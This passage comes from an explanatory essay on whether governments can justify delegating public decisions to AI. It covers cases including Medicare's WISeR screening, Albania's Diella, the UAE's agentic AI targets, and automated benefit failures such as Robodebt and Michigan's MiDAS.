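# Delegating public decisions to AI: whether it can be justified, and how a system's consistency is checked over time

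## What does it mean to hand a public decision to an AI system, and who is doing it?

Delegating a public decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means having software make, or help make, a decision that the law assigns to a government, such as who receives a benefit, which tax return an inspector examines, or which company wins a contract. Governments have used computers this way for decades, at first mostly to work out entitlements from rules written by people. Later they adopted statistical models, which use past cases to estimate, for example, how likely a claim is to contain a false statement. In the past few years, governments have also begun to give work to language models, the software behind chatbots, and most recently to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

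Announcements about such systems tend to blur three distinct terms. In an *automated decision*, software determines the outcome for a person or matter, and no official decides the case. *Decision support* is software that scores, ranks, selects or drafts while an official formally decides. *Discretion* is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between outcomes in a given case. For example, officials have no discretion if a statute requires them to refuse anyone with savings above a limit, but they have some if it also allows an exception for hardship.

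The legal scholars Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, distinguish six degrees of automation, from decision support to full automation. Software may summarise information and lay out options, recommend a single outcome, carry one out unless a person intervenes, pass the process to a person, replace a person's decision with a different one, or run the whole process and execute the result without anyone's involvement. The scholars avoid the narrower test in European data protection law, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, because a token human step would be enough to take a decision outside that definition. They also observe that an official who is allowed only to follow a checklist already decides much as a computer would.

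### One claim, handled four ways

In an invented case, a woman claims housing support after her employer cuts her hours. The law grants support to people with savings below 10,000 euros and lets the office waive that limit in cases of hardship. She has 11,000 euros in her account, but 3,000 of that belongs to her sister and will pay for a funeral.

An official working alone reads the form, sees the balance and calls the woman. She explains, the official asks for a letter from the sister, and then either leaves the 3,000 euros out of the calculation or applies the hardship exception. This takes weeks, and a colleague might have refused. But one person has seen the whole case, and the woman can ask that person to explain the decision.

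The official's screen might also show a score. Before anyone opens the file, a model has compared the claim with earlier ones and marked it as a high risk for misstatement. The law is unchanged, and the official still decides and can still make calls about the claim. But a good deal may have changed in practice, depending on how many files the official must close that day and on what happens to officials who depart from the score.

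In the third version software decides and an official hears appeals. The program takes the woman's income from the tax authority and her balance from the bank, finds that 11,000 is more than 10,000, and sends a refusal within seconds. It has no field for funerals. The hardship exception still exists, but it has moved to the appeal, where an official meets the case for the first time, and only if the woman writes in. (Statutes in Australia and New Zealand already let departments arrange for a computer to make certain decisions.)

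An AI agent would read the form, notice the balance, write to the woman to ask where the money came from, read the sister's letter, weigh the hardship, draft the reasons and order the payment. To her, this may feel closer to dealing with the first official than to getting the instant refusal. But the agent would also take over the choice of what evidence to collect and the use of discretion, which the simpler program did not. If she appealed, the official hearing her case would start from a file the agent put together.

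How much a government delegates therefore does not depend on how advanced its software is. A government delegates more of a decision to a crude program that refuses claims on its own than to a very capable language model that drafts letters for an official to correct.

### How the software reaches an answer

In a rule-based system, programmers turn the statute into instructions such as "if savings exceed 10,000, refuse", and the computer works through them in order. The same entries produce the same result until somebody edits the code. Anyone who has the code and can read it can predict the result of a claim, and can find where the programmers had to settle something the statute left open, such as which month's balance counts.

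A predictive model estimates an outcome from patterns in past cases. In a simple version, called logistic regression, each fact about a claim becomes a number $x_i$ and carries a weight $w_i$, and the estimated probability of, say, a misstatement is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n.$$

A program sets the weights, adjusting them until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes of old cases as closely as possible. Suppose it sets $w_0=-3$, the weight for a recent change of address to 1.2 and the weight for irregular earnings to 2.0. A claim with neither feature then gets a probability of about 5%, and a claim with both gets about 55%. People choose the threshold above which a claim goes to an investigator. A reader can inspect a formula this short, but the weight for irregular earnings describes old files and gives no legal ground for treating the current claimant in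 any particular way. Larger models combine hundreds of facts through thousands of branching steps, so a reader learns very little by inspecting them.

A language model breaks its input into words and parts of words, computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from billions of weights, which the developer has fitted to a very large amount of writing and then adjusted so that the model follows instructions. In an agent, some of the text the model produces is a command, such as one to fetch a tax record. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the loop continues until the model produces an outcome. An official can read the agency's instructions to the model, which are in plain language, but those instructions do not determine the answer the way code does. Many systems also pick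 the next piece partly at random, so the same claim can come out differently on a second run.

Only the rule-based system is practical to read in advance, and only if the government lets people see the code. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards point out that commercial secrecy often keeps the code hidden. They argue that government systems are growing more opaque as their makers move from rules to statistical models and then to language models run by private companies. The practical substitute for reading a language model is to test it by running many cases through it and examining the outputs.

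### Announced targets and systems in use

The United Arab Emirates has set the broadest target considered here. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, WAM. The government will judge ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopt it. On 18 May the cabinet approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

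The first agents followed that week. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described four: one supports procurement teams, one helps to verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. These are modest uses, mostly decision support or internal administration. The Cabinet AI Advisor, which Sheikh Mohammed presented in September, is also decision support. Its 32 AI assistants analyse policies and draft laws and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). A week later, a ministerial council reviewed the first phase. It had consisted of training, surveying services and setting priorities, and the ministries' own projects were still to launch, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development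 reviews Second Phase* (2026).

By November the wording of the target had softened. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy that the cabinet approved on the 25th calls for a move to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. It also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, a figure that means little without a baseline. A public assistant called Mira should open to users in March 2027, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the whole programme "assistive AI", though this may only be a different translation from the Arabic. On the evidence so far, the Emirates have introduced assistants rather than the autonomous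 decisions they announced. Whether the target is plausible depends on which of these it covers. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones in high volume, but that trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

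US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as "high-impact", according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Federal policy applies that label where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The total is a limited measure of delegation because it counts uses, not decisions. A tool that tidies meeting notes and a tool that screens a million claims each count once. Caputo also notes that the same agencies were losing expert staff while under orders to adopt AI faster, which leaves fewer people to check the output.

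Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards report at least 55 automated systems in British government, a figure they take from a register kept by a legal charity, the Public Law Project. Their examples include a tool that predicts which social tenants will fail to pay rent and another that profiles prisoners to determine where they serve their sentence.

### WISeR: screening claims in Medicare

One American programme shows in more detail how partial delegation works in real cases. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Its traditional branch has made little use of prior authorisation, which requires an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began to test it more widely in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called Wasteful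 and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), runs until the end of 2031 and covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. About 1.1 million people in traditional Medicare nationwide received at least one of the covered services in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

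Private companies, one per state, use AI to run the screening under terms set out in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A doctor may send a request before treatment. If the doctor does not, the company reviews the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays, so the screening can't be avoided. WISeR changes who applies Medicare's coverage rules and when, but not the rules themselves.

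How much WISeR delegates to AI depends on whether a request is approved or refused. CMS requires a licensed clinician to determine every recommendation against payment, so for refusals the AI is formally decision support. For approvals, the head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, said that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases in which the clinical data support approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. That sounds like an automated decision, although the contractors say in the same article that people make the final decisions on approvals. Letting software approve requests but requiring a clinician to refuse them is appealing because a wrongful refusal hurts a patient, while a wrongful approval costs money. But this protects patients only to the extent that the clinician actually reviews the case.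 A radiologist in Tulsa told CBS News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and that the refusal then cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI garbled such records, but Humata's head said he had not heard of any case of this.

The contractors also have a financial stake in the result, because CMS pays them a percentage of the spending their reviews avert. To offset the incentive to refuse, CMS says in a question-and-answer sheet that it withholds or reclaims payment for any refusal that a patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal, and that it may remove a company with a high error rate. But if nobody appeals a refusal, the contractor still gets its share of the saving.

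Use of the covered treatments has fallen. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, two health researchers, compared the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the first six months after it. Steroid injections into the spine dropped by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and without that the figures support both the programme's defenders and its critics. (They also measure prior authorisation as a whole. A paper form might have had a similar effect.)

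Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* summarises these records. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

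### What European law will require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the harm they could do. Its "high-risk" category covers systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The category also includes many uses in policing, asylum, education and the courts. These systems are allowed, but their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use one. The Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the program that refused the woman's claim over 1,000 euros. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the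 group that contains these public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month.

### Two questions

Can a government justify handing decisions of this kind to an AI system when doing so makes them faster and more even-handed but may weaken democratic control and the rights of the people affected? And how can anyone tell whether an approved system still behaves the same way months later?

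Whether delegating a public decision to AI can be justified depends on how the system's consistency is checked over time, because every justification refers to a particular system, the one that a minister authorised, an auditor tested or a court examined. When a supplier changes a model, the rule that claimants actually face may change too, without the vote and published text that accompany a legislature's change to a benefit rule. Caputo therefore proposes that American law treat some model updates as amendments to the rule the model applies, and require a fresh legal procedure for them. The problem may arise within months of a system's launch. WISeR went live in January, and in the spring, CBS News reported, executives at some of the contractors said they were still adding features to their products. A test of the January version could not have shown whether those additions altered any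 patient's outcome.

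## What do governments stand to gain?

Supporters of delegation say that software decides faster than officials, costs less, gets more cases right, treats like cases alike, and isn't open to bribery or favouritism. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because a system can deliver one without another. The program in the invented housing example was fast, cheap and even-handed, but it refused the claim because it wrongly counted money for a funeral as savings.

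### Speed and cost

A decision that applies the law correctly can still be unjust to the claimant if it comes too late. Housing support that arrives after an eviction cannot prevent it, and a refusal that takes six months keeps a family from looking for help elsewhere.

Waits grow quickly when an office decides even slightly fewer claims than it receives. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each week and officials can decide 950. After a year, 2,600 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits almost three weeks before anyone opens her file. If software decides the 200 simplest claims each week, the officials receive only 800, work through 150 old ones, and clear the backlog in about 17 weeks. People whose claims are still decided by officials benefit too, provided the government doesn't dismiss the officials whose time has been freed. Mistakes reduce the gain. If one in ten of the software's decisions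 is appealed, and an appeal takes as much work as five first decisions, the weekly surplus falls from 150 to 50 and clearing the backlog takes a year.

Real figures on speed are harder to interpret. Oklahoma's contractor for WISeR, the Medicare screening programme, claims it can give an "immediate yes". That is an improvement on slower prior authorisation, but it adds a step for doctors who rarely had to request approval before. In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama says that putting public services online ended the queues at government offices and cut costs for families and businesses, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. He may well be right, but ordinary online forms can also end queues, so the improvement may not be due to AI.

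The argument about cost depends on volume. Software has a large fixed cost $F$ and a small cost $c$ for each case, so the average cost of $n$ decisions is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

If a system costs 5 million euros to build and 50 cents per claim to run, and an official costs 40 euros per claim, the system becomes cheaper after about 127,000 claims. A national benefit easily passes that number, while a small licensing office may never reach it. The calculation also has to include the cost of human checks, appeals, and new tests whenever a supplier changes the model, which governments tend to leave out when they announce savings.

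A second, more important omission is the source of the savings. Software can save money by reducing administrative costs or by paying out less, and only the first is plainly an efficiency. A program that wrongly refuses one claim in twenty will look very economical if few people appeal. The savings under WISeR are ambiguous for the same reason.

### Even treatment of like cases

Some of the best evidence for delegation concerns human decision-makers. In the United States, an asylum officer interviews an applicant and then either grants asylum or, in most cases, refers the claim to an immigration court. Within each of the eight regional offices, cases go to officers at random. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) used this random assignment to measure how much the decision depends on the officer. They analysed 133,000 decisions that 884 officers made over seven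 years, all on applicants from eleven countries that produce many valid claims.

The comparison is convincing because cases are assigned at random. One officer may get many weak cases in a month, but over hundreds of cases from the same country the mix evens out. If two officers in the same building still grant asylum at very different rates, the most likely explanation is a difference between the officers.

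In one office, 60% of the officers granted asylum to Chinese applicants at rates that differed from the office's average by more than 50%. (If the average were 40%, that would mean below 20% or above 60%.) Some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it in as many as 68% of their cases. These differences remained even though supervisors had reviewed the decisions before the offices released them.

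The immigration courts were no more consistent. The scholars also studied 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, and found that one Miami judge granted 5% of Colombian claims while another in the same building granted 88%. An applicant's chances also varied with the judge's sex and previous career. For comparison, the scholars point out that American judges' prison sentences differed by about 17% in the mid-1980s, which seemed bad enough to justify federal sentencing guidelines.

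Asylum is an extreme case, since the official must often decide whether a stranger is telling the truth about events abroad. But benefit decisions have varied widely too. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a 1972 article on 252 examiners who heard appeals against refused disability benefits. Nineteen overturned 66% to 80% of the refusals, and 26 overturned 21% to 30%. Some of that spread may reflect differences in the cases. All these figures show how widely human officials can differ, but they are old and may not hold today.

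A program that applies one written rule removes this kind of luck, which helps a claimant who would have drawn the harsh official. But the rule can still be wrong, since software that refused every Chinese applicant would also show no spread. Even treatment also requires the software to recognise which cases are alike, and a program with no field for funerals treats the sister's 3,000 euros like anyone else's savings. A language model can also give different answers to the same claim on different runs, so a government can't assume that replacing many officials with one model gives it one standard.

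Uniformity also changes how far a mistake spreads. A harsh officer harms the people whose cases he handles, while a wrong setting in a national system affects everyone, as in some of the failures described in the next section. The usual answer is that software is easier to correct. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people, so an agency can fix a fault it might never train out of a human official. That is plausible for a rule in code but less obvious for a language model, where a change that fixes one kind of case may disrupt another. With either type of system, somebody has to find the fault before it can be fixed.

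The asylum scholars recommended more training and stronger, more independent appeals. They did not propose handing the decisions to machines or want quotas for officers. An agency could also publish each officer's grant rate by nationality, which would show how much officers differ without delegating any decisions. The scholars' findings make a strong case against the status quo, but governments have to weigh delegation against these other remedies.

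### Accuracy and the New York bail study

The best-known evidence that software can decide more accurately than people predates the age of language models. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) examines arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court, which makes this decision unusually close to a pure prediction. The researchers trained a model on the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record, but not race, and tested whether it would have chosen better than the judges.

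They ran into what researchers call the selective-labels problem. Court records show whether a released defendant came back, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, because judges had reasons for jailing those people. A judge may have noticed that a young man was agitated and had nobody in court to support him, while the file records only his age and a short criminal record. A model that compares him with released men who have similar files will predict that he would return, so the judge's decision will look like a mistake even though the judge had more information.

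To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, in round numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judges' 90 missed court. They can have the model jail the ten it ranks as riskiest, then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with the figure for the strict judges' 80, without guessing what any jailed person would have done. In this comparison, the model chose better than the strict judges.

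The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation that applied the model to every defendant. The model cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures than before. The researchers also found that a rule of this kind could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants, because judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest. For the full simulation, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released ones with similar files. They tested how much worse jailed defendants would have to behave than similar released ones to erase the gain, which makes the estimate more credible but does not confirm it.

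It was also a simulation in the sense that no judge used the model and no defendant was released because of it. Judges who receive a score may ignore it, or follow it only when it agrees with them, and lawyers and police may adapt to it. The field evidence from WISeR in 2026 does not show whether the accuracy would hold up in a working agency, because it measures the number of treatments rather than the number of correct decisions. A proper test would need an independent judgement on a sample of cases, including approved ones, because nobody has a reason to appeal those.

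### When a good prediction makes a poor decision

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that even if the model predicts better than the judges, this would not justify letting it decide. They criticize software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight prominent examples, including risk scores for defendants, and concluded that the same objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the software would not easily remove those objections.

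The central objection is that a decision requires knowing what an action will change, and a prediction alone does not supply this. For a defendant with the features $x$, the bail model estimates the probability of a missed hearing after an ordinary release:

$$P(\text{missed hearing}\mid x,\ \text{release}).$$

To choose well, a court would also want to know how far that probability falls if it does something else:

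$$P(\text{missed hearing}\mid x,\ \text{release})-P(\text{missed hearing}\mid x,\ \text{release with a reminder}).$$

Two defendants may each have a 40% risk of missing court. One loses track of dates, and a text message would cut his risk to 10%. The other plans to leave the state, so a text message would do nothing. The model correctly gives both the same score, but the best decision is different for each. Similarly, irregular earnings may predict an error on a benefits form, but the benefits office can't tell from that prediction whether to send an investigator or help the claimant fill in the form.

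Wang and colleagues add that developers usually train the model to predict something they can measure, which may differ from what the government cares about. For example, they may use missed hearings to stand in for flight, or arrests to stand in for crime. Past cases may also differ from future ones, and some events in a person's life are hard for anyone to predict from a file. They argue that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm, rather than the people it affects having to show that it does.

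Defenders reply that algorithms have to be compared with real officials. Judges also guess from past cases and confuse a missed hearing with flight, often in a few minutes. Caputo cites the bail research to support the view that an algorithm may improve on biased or inattentive judges, but also cites research on bias and lost privacy. Listing the flaws in a score isn't enough if the alternative is the Miami immigration court.

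This reply answers the complaint that models make mistakes, since officials make them too, perhaps more often. It is weaker against the objection about actions. A judge can ask why a defendant missed the last hearing and order a reminder, and an official can telephone the woman with 11,000 euros in her account. Software that only ranks people by risk makes it easy to stop asking such questions. A government with the money to build a predictive system could also spend it on reminders, training or more staff, so the fair test is whether the system does better than those options as well as better than officials do now.

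### Bribery and favour: Albania's Diella

An AI system can't accept a bidder's hospitality, has no relatives in the construction business, and has no career for a minister to threaten. In a country with corrupt tendering, that seems a strong reason to let it choose who wins public contracts. Albania has made this argument more boldly than any other government. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella, "sun" in Albanian, would join his cabinet. He told his party that Diella would decide tenders instead of ministries, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported the claims that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent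 free from corruption".

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had already launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from the government's website. Months after the promotion, the German broadcaster DW still described a smiling avatar on that website that greeted users with simple answers.

A year on, Diella's role in tenders remained unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been completed, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Businesses would no longer have to collect certificates, because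 Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. It would also oversee how officials write specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids. People would still make the decisions, according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The plan has therefore moved from automated decisions to decision support, and no tender has yet tested the anti-corruption claim.

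Rama also gave up the idea of a sealed, incorruptible judge. He announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement tasks, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. "The process will not be closed off on Diella's screen," he said, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, and he acknowledged that this contradicted the original message. This plan is more sensible because a losing bidder has little reason to accept that the machine is honest, but may accept a record showing how each offer scored.

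Prosecutors investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, accuse its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of rigging tenders as part of a criminal group. By August 2026 courts had ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets linked to the alleged scheme, but prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone has used the platform for wrongdoing. Karçanaj was at first under house arrest, but by October the High Court had instead ordered her to report to the police twice a month and barred her from leaving the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*.

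Prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring companies through unlawfully set criteria, and two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into dropping their appeals, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. A court may reject these accusations, but they describe how tender-rigging can work, and very little of it involves comparing the bids. A program that scored the bids correctly would still apply the unlawful criteria, and it could not detect that a competitor had withdrawn out of fear. Rama now promises oversight of the specifications, which would address the unlawful criteria but not the intimidation.

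Albania has a longer record with an alternative remedy, opening more tenders to competition. By Rama's figures, tenders that officials negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He was defending his own government, and the figures are shares of procedures, not of money spent. Even so, the drop came before AI had any role in choosing suppliers.

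When Albania's virtual minister, Diella, first appeared, one Albanian wrote on Facebook, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected an opposition challenge to the decrees behind Diella, but its reasons ruled out shifting blame in this way. The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. The court also said that institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

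The promise of an incorruptible minister leaves out the risk of manipulation. Delegation moves the opportunity to grant favours from many procurement officials to the few people who can alter the system's instructions, data or scoring. A small group is easier to watch but more valuable to bribe. Someone could favour a bidder by changing the weight for delivery time only slightly on the morning of one tender and changing it back that night. A losing bidder who checked every page of the offers would find nothing wrong unless the record also showed which version of the system had scored them.

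## What went wrong in the systems that failed?

Governments in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa each built a faulty check into a system that handled tens of thousands of people or more, and the shortest-lived check ran for almost two years. All four systems dealt with benefits, so the mistakes affected people with little money to absorb them. None of the systems used a language model, and the best known, Australia's Robodebt, used no maths more advanced than division.

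### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared these reports with the yearly earnings that employers send to the tax office. Where the two differed most, officers read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From 2015 the department replaced this work with a scheme that became known as Robodebt, in which software decided whether a person owed money for past overpayments, and how much.

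Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, describes the procedure in an overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When the two sets of earnings differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If she didn't answer, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Wherever the average was too high for full benefit, it recorded an overpayment. The department then docked current payments, seized tax refunds or sent debt collectors, and could add a 10% penalty.

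Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, in which she earns nothing. She reports zero each time, correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her 26,000 dollars and gives the whole financial year as the period, which the rules allowed. The software then assigns her

$$\bar{y}=\frac{26{,}000}{26}=1{,}000$$

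dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. To keep the sums simple, say that full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and that each dollar earned above 150 reduces it by 50 cents. For earnings $y$ above 150, the benefit is

$$B(y)=600-0.5\,(y-150).$$

With no earnings, the woman was entitled to 600 dollars and received 600. With earnings of 1,000 she would have been entitled to only 175, so the software finds an overpayment of 425 dollars in each fortnight on benefit:

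$$13\times 425=5{,}525.$$

The penalty brings this to 6,077.50 dollars. She owes nothing.

If the employer had entered the exact dates of the job, the software would have divided 26,000 by 13 and found no debt. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it goes wrong when work is irregular or stops partway through the year, as it does for many people who claim income support. Even the discrepancy that opened the woman's case had an innocent explanation, since she had no reason to report her wages to the benefits office while she wasn't claiming.

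Recipients could still avoid a debt by proving what they had earned, up to five years later. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments to review, and at that rate the software would average the recipient's income in about 520,000 of them without any response. Some people who did respond had their income averaged anyway, because they confirmed a correct yearly total and nobody had warned them that the software would average it.

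Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people.

Robodebt's problems were not hard to discover. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, from Community Legal Centres Australia, recounts that members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. The government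 kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and a settlement worth 1.2 billion dollars followed in 2020. By then some people had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices, and the royal commission heard from their mothers.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency delegated a graver judgement to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people had obtained unemployment benefit by fraud. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had followed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). An overpayment alone does not establish fraud, because it may be an honest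 mistake by the claimant or the agency. Fraud involves knowing deception, and a benefits database contains little evidence of what claimants knew.

In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had also failed to properly notify people MiDAS flagged for fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Open Minds puts the number of false accusations at 20,000 or more, while Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people with valid claims were accused.

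The auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Open Minds derives an error rate of 92% from this figure, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives 93%. Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate across all accusations, because innocent people may be more likely to appeal, although the defective notices stopped some of them from appealing at all. But even if the true rate were half as high, nearly half of the accusations would have been false.

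Claimants sued in 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state agreed to reforms in 2017 but kept resisting compensation until its Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in 2022. That October the state settled for 20 million US dollars, though not everyone falsely accused qualified for a share. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first MiDAS accusations.

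### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud, and civil servants reviewed the claims it flagged. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that dual nationality was among the characteristics that raised a family's score, and that the reviewers were not told why a score was high. They therefore could not discard a bad reason, such as a second passport, or look into a good one. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

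The benefits law, not the score, determined how much a family had to repay, and the authority and the courts read that law as all or nothing. Suppose a family received 10,000 euros in a year and couldn't prove that it had paid 300 euros of its own share of the costs. It could owe the full 10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim a few hundred. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents, but a parliamentary inquiry did not report until December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

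### South Africa's deposit test

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults who cannot support themselves. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses software to decide whether an applicant is poor enough. The software checks official databases, such as those of the tax authority and the unemployment insurance fund, and bank records of how much money came into the applicant's account that month. More than 624 rand disqualifies her. If the two sources conflict, the software relies on the bank records.

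The databases are out of date, so a person can lose the grant because of a job she no longer has. This was clear from the grant's first year. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections were based on the unemployment fund's records, and SASSA later said that up to 85% of those (almost 1.8 million) might be wrong.

The bank check has the opposite weakness, since the amounts may be right but don't show what the money is for. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a South African case much like the sister's funeral money in the invented housing claim. An applicant collects her family's contributions to an aunt's funeral and then fails the means test. Loans also count, as does money she receives for someone without an account. The groups that challenged the system in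 court also said it double-counted payments within a household. If a woman receives 700 rand and transfers it to her brother for food, both may be over the limit.

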